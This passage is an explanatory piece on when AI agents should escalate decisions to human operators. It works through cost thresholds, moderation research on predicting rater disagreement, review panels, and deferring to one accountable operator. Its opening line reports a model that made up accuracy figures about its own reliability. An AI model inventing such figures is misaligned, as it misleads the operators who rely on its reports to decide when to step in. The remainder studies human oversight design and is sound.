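This shows that the model learned to apply the rule, but not that it learned to recognise its own mistakes. Without the sentence, it made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. Few real alerts include a reliable statement of how likely the agent is to be right.

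### A request that splits operators 70/30

Suppose 70% of a team's operators would approve a certain request and 30% would refuse it. If an agent doesn't know who is on shift, its best guess is "approve", which has a 70% chance of matching the operator on duty. If a wrong guess is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should act only when its guess is more than 75% likely to be right, so here it should ask. Acting has an average penalty of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 1 for asking.

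The agent will have to ask every time such a request arrives, and the result will depend on who is on shift, because two randomly chosen operators would give different answers 42% of the time. The need to ask also depends on how much worse an error is estimated to be than a question. If an error is only three times as bad, the threshold for approving without asking falls to 67%, and the agent should approve every such request.

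The right remedy depends on the kind of disagreement. If operators differ from each other but each always gives the same answer, an agent that knows who is on shift can predict the answer and never needs to ask. This saves time, but the requester's chances still depend on who is on shift, and without the agent's questions nobody is reminded of that. If the operators discussed such requests once and wrote down a rule, the agent would not need to ask and the answers would be consistent. If every operator approves such requests 70% of the time, knowing who is on shift doesn't help the agent predict the answer.

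### Which cases to send to people

The 70/30 example assumes that the agent knows how operators would split. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, try to predict such splits from disagreement among AI agents. They created five agents by giving one model different instructions, such as to focus on preventing harm or on protecting free expression. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. The system then checked whether at least four of the five agreed, and how similar their explanations were.

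| What the agents did | Posts, out of 1,000 | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, with different reasons | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agreed, with similar reasons | 41 | 0.59 |
| Disagreed, with different reasons | 635 | 0.73 |
| Disagreed, with similar reasons | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak recommend human review for the last group, where agents noticed the same things but weighed them differently. Their combined signal correlated with human disagreement at 0.41, compared with 0.34 for the split in the agents' votes alone. When all five agents had the same instructions, the combined signal no longer outperformed a simpler measure.

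The agents' explanations seem to add less than their votes. Average human disagreement was about 0.36 higher where the agents disagreed than where they agreed. Among the posts where the agents disagreed, it differed by only 0.08 between those with similar reasons and those with different ones. Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating decisions when agents agree for similar reasons, but people disagreed more about those posts than about posts where agents agreed for different reasons. There were only 41 such posts, so this could be chance. The method needs five model responses per post, and they haven't tested it with working moderators.

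A post that raters disagree about may not need human review. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) shows why with a simple set of penalties: 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one, and 0.5 for asking a person. It treats the share of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic.

| Raters who call it toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Cost of asking | Cheapest choice |
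|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Leave it up |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Remove it or ask |
| 80% | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Remove it |

Asking about an evenly split comment is no better than removing it. Asking helps most when only about one rater in six calls the comment toxic.

Yadav tested both goals with a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments. The model's confidence was almost uncorrelated with human disagreement (−0.04). A measure based on six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, correlated with disagreement at 0.60. But for reducing costs, escalating by the model's confidence worked better, and the six-question measure did about as well as choosing comments at random.

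Yadav concludes that human disagreement and decision risk are nearly unrelated and need different signals. The arithmetic supports this only when one kind of error is worse than the other. If both are equally bad, a comment that splits raters evenly is also the riskiest to decide automatically. The model's confidence worked well partly by luck. The model called too many comments toxic, so only about 24% of raters called a comment toxic when the model rated it at 50%, and this happened to be close to the point where asking a human helps most. The six-question measure barely predicted disagreement in a second dataset about hate speech.

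Wawer and Chudziak score their method by how well it finds posts that divide people. That is the right test if the aim is to bring value conflicts to human attention, but it doesn't show that reviewing those posts would prevent the most serious mistakes.

### Panels for disputed posts

Sending a contested post to one moderator only replaces the agent's guess with that moderator's opinion. Venire, the tool that Koshy and colleagues built for Reddit, learns from moderation logs how each moderator tends to decide, and recommends a panel of several moderators when it predicts a dispute. In one version of the design, moderators couldn't see their colleagues' votes before casting their own.

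The researchers simulated this with about 16,000 comments held out from the training data, each rated for toxicity by five people. One person's rating served as the first decision. If the system chose the comment for review, a second person voted, and a third broke any tie. The best strategy was to review comments when the first decision conflicted with the predicted majority. When just over 30% of comments were reviewed this way, the final decisions matched the majority of all five raters almost as often as when every comment was reviewed.

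In a more realistic test, with a real community's rule against rudeness and far less training data, the system had to send about 60% of comments to panels to get a similar result. The system and people both predicted disputes with 62% accuracy.

Choosing the comments with the highest predicted disagreement found more disputes than random selection but did little to improve consistency, because panels also disagree about contested cases. A panel of three would approve the 70/30 request 78% of the time, so two separate panels would still reach different decisions 34% of the time, compared with 42% for single operators. Panels are better at catching a first decision that most colleagues would reject than at making decisions consistent. They take two or three people's time per case, and lasting differences of opinion need a rule, which the panel's discussion might help to write.

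Moderators who tried Venire while role-playing as newcomers to an unfamiliar community said it helped them decide when to ask for a panel. The study didn't measure whether a live moderation team became more consistent.

### Following one accountable operator

A team could have its agent follow one named person. Some Reddit teams already defer to a head moderator when they set policy. Following one person removes the differences between shifts, so similar requests get similar answers and people can learn what to expect. Koshy and colleagues note that inconsistent moderation frustrates users and makes a community's norms harder to learn.

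Another argument rests on who has the authority to decide. Yadav treats escalation as a transfer of responsibility to someone entitled to decide, because a contested post may have no right answer. If a manager is accountable for the consequences of approvals, she has a claim to decide how much risk the agent takes, even if most of her staff would choose differently.

Pooling decisions can also produce a policy that nobody holds. Suppose a purchase should be approved only if the supplier is reliable and the need is urgent. One operator thinks both conditions are met, another thinks only the supplier is reliable, and a third thinks only the need is urgent. Two of the three refuse the purchase, although two think the supplier is reliable and two think the need is urgent. An agent that follows one person's reasoning avoids this problem.

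The counterargument is that consistency also spreads mistakes. If one operator wrongly trusts a supplier, colleagues on other shifts may catch some of the bad purchases, but an agent that copies her everywhere will approve them all. She has the authority to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch one attack, but a dangerous login is still dangerous if she judges it harmless. The bail results also suggest caution about copying one person, because a judge chosen at random would probably have done worse than the algorithm when overriding it.

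The argument is therefore stronger for thresholds and values than for facts. An agent could take its threshold from the accountable operator while the team checks its predictions against outcomes and a second operator independently judges a sample of the agent's cases. These checks take up some of the time the agent was meant to save, and the accountable operator has to be willing to change her mind when the evidence is against her view.
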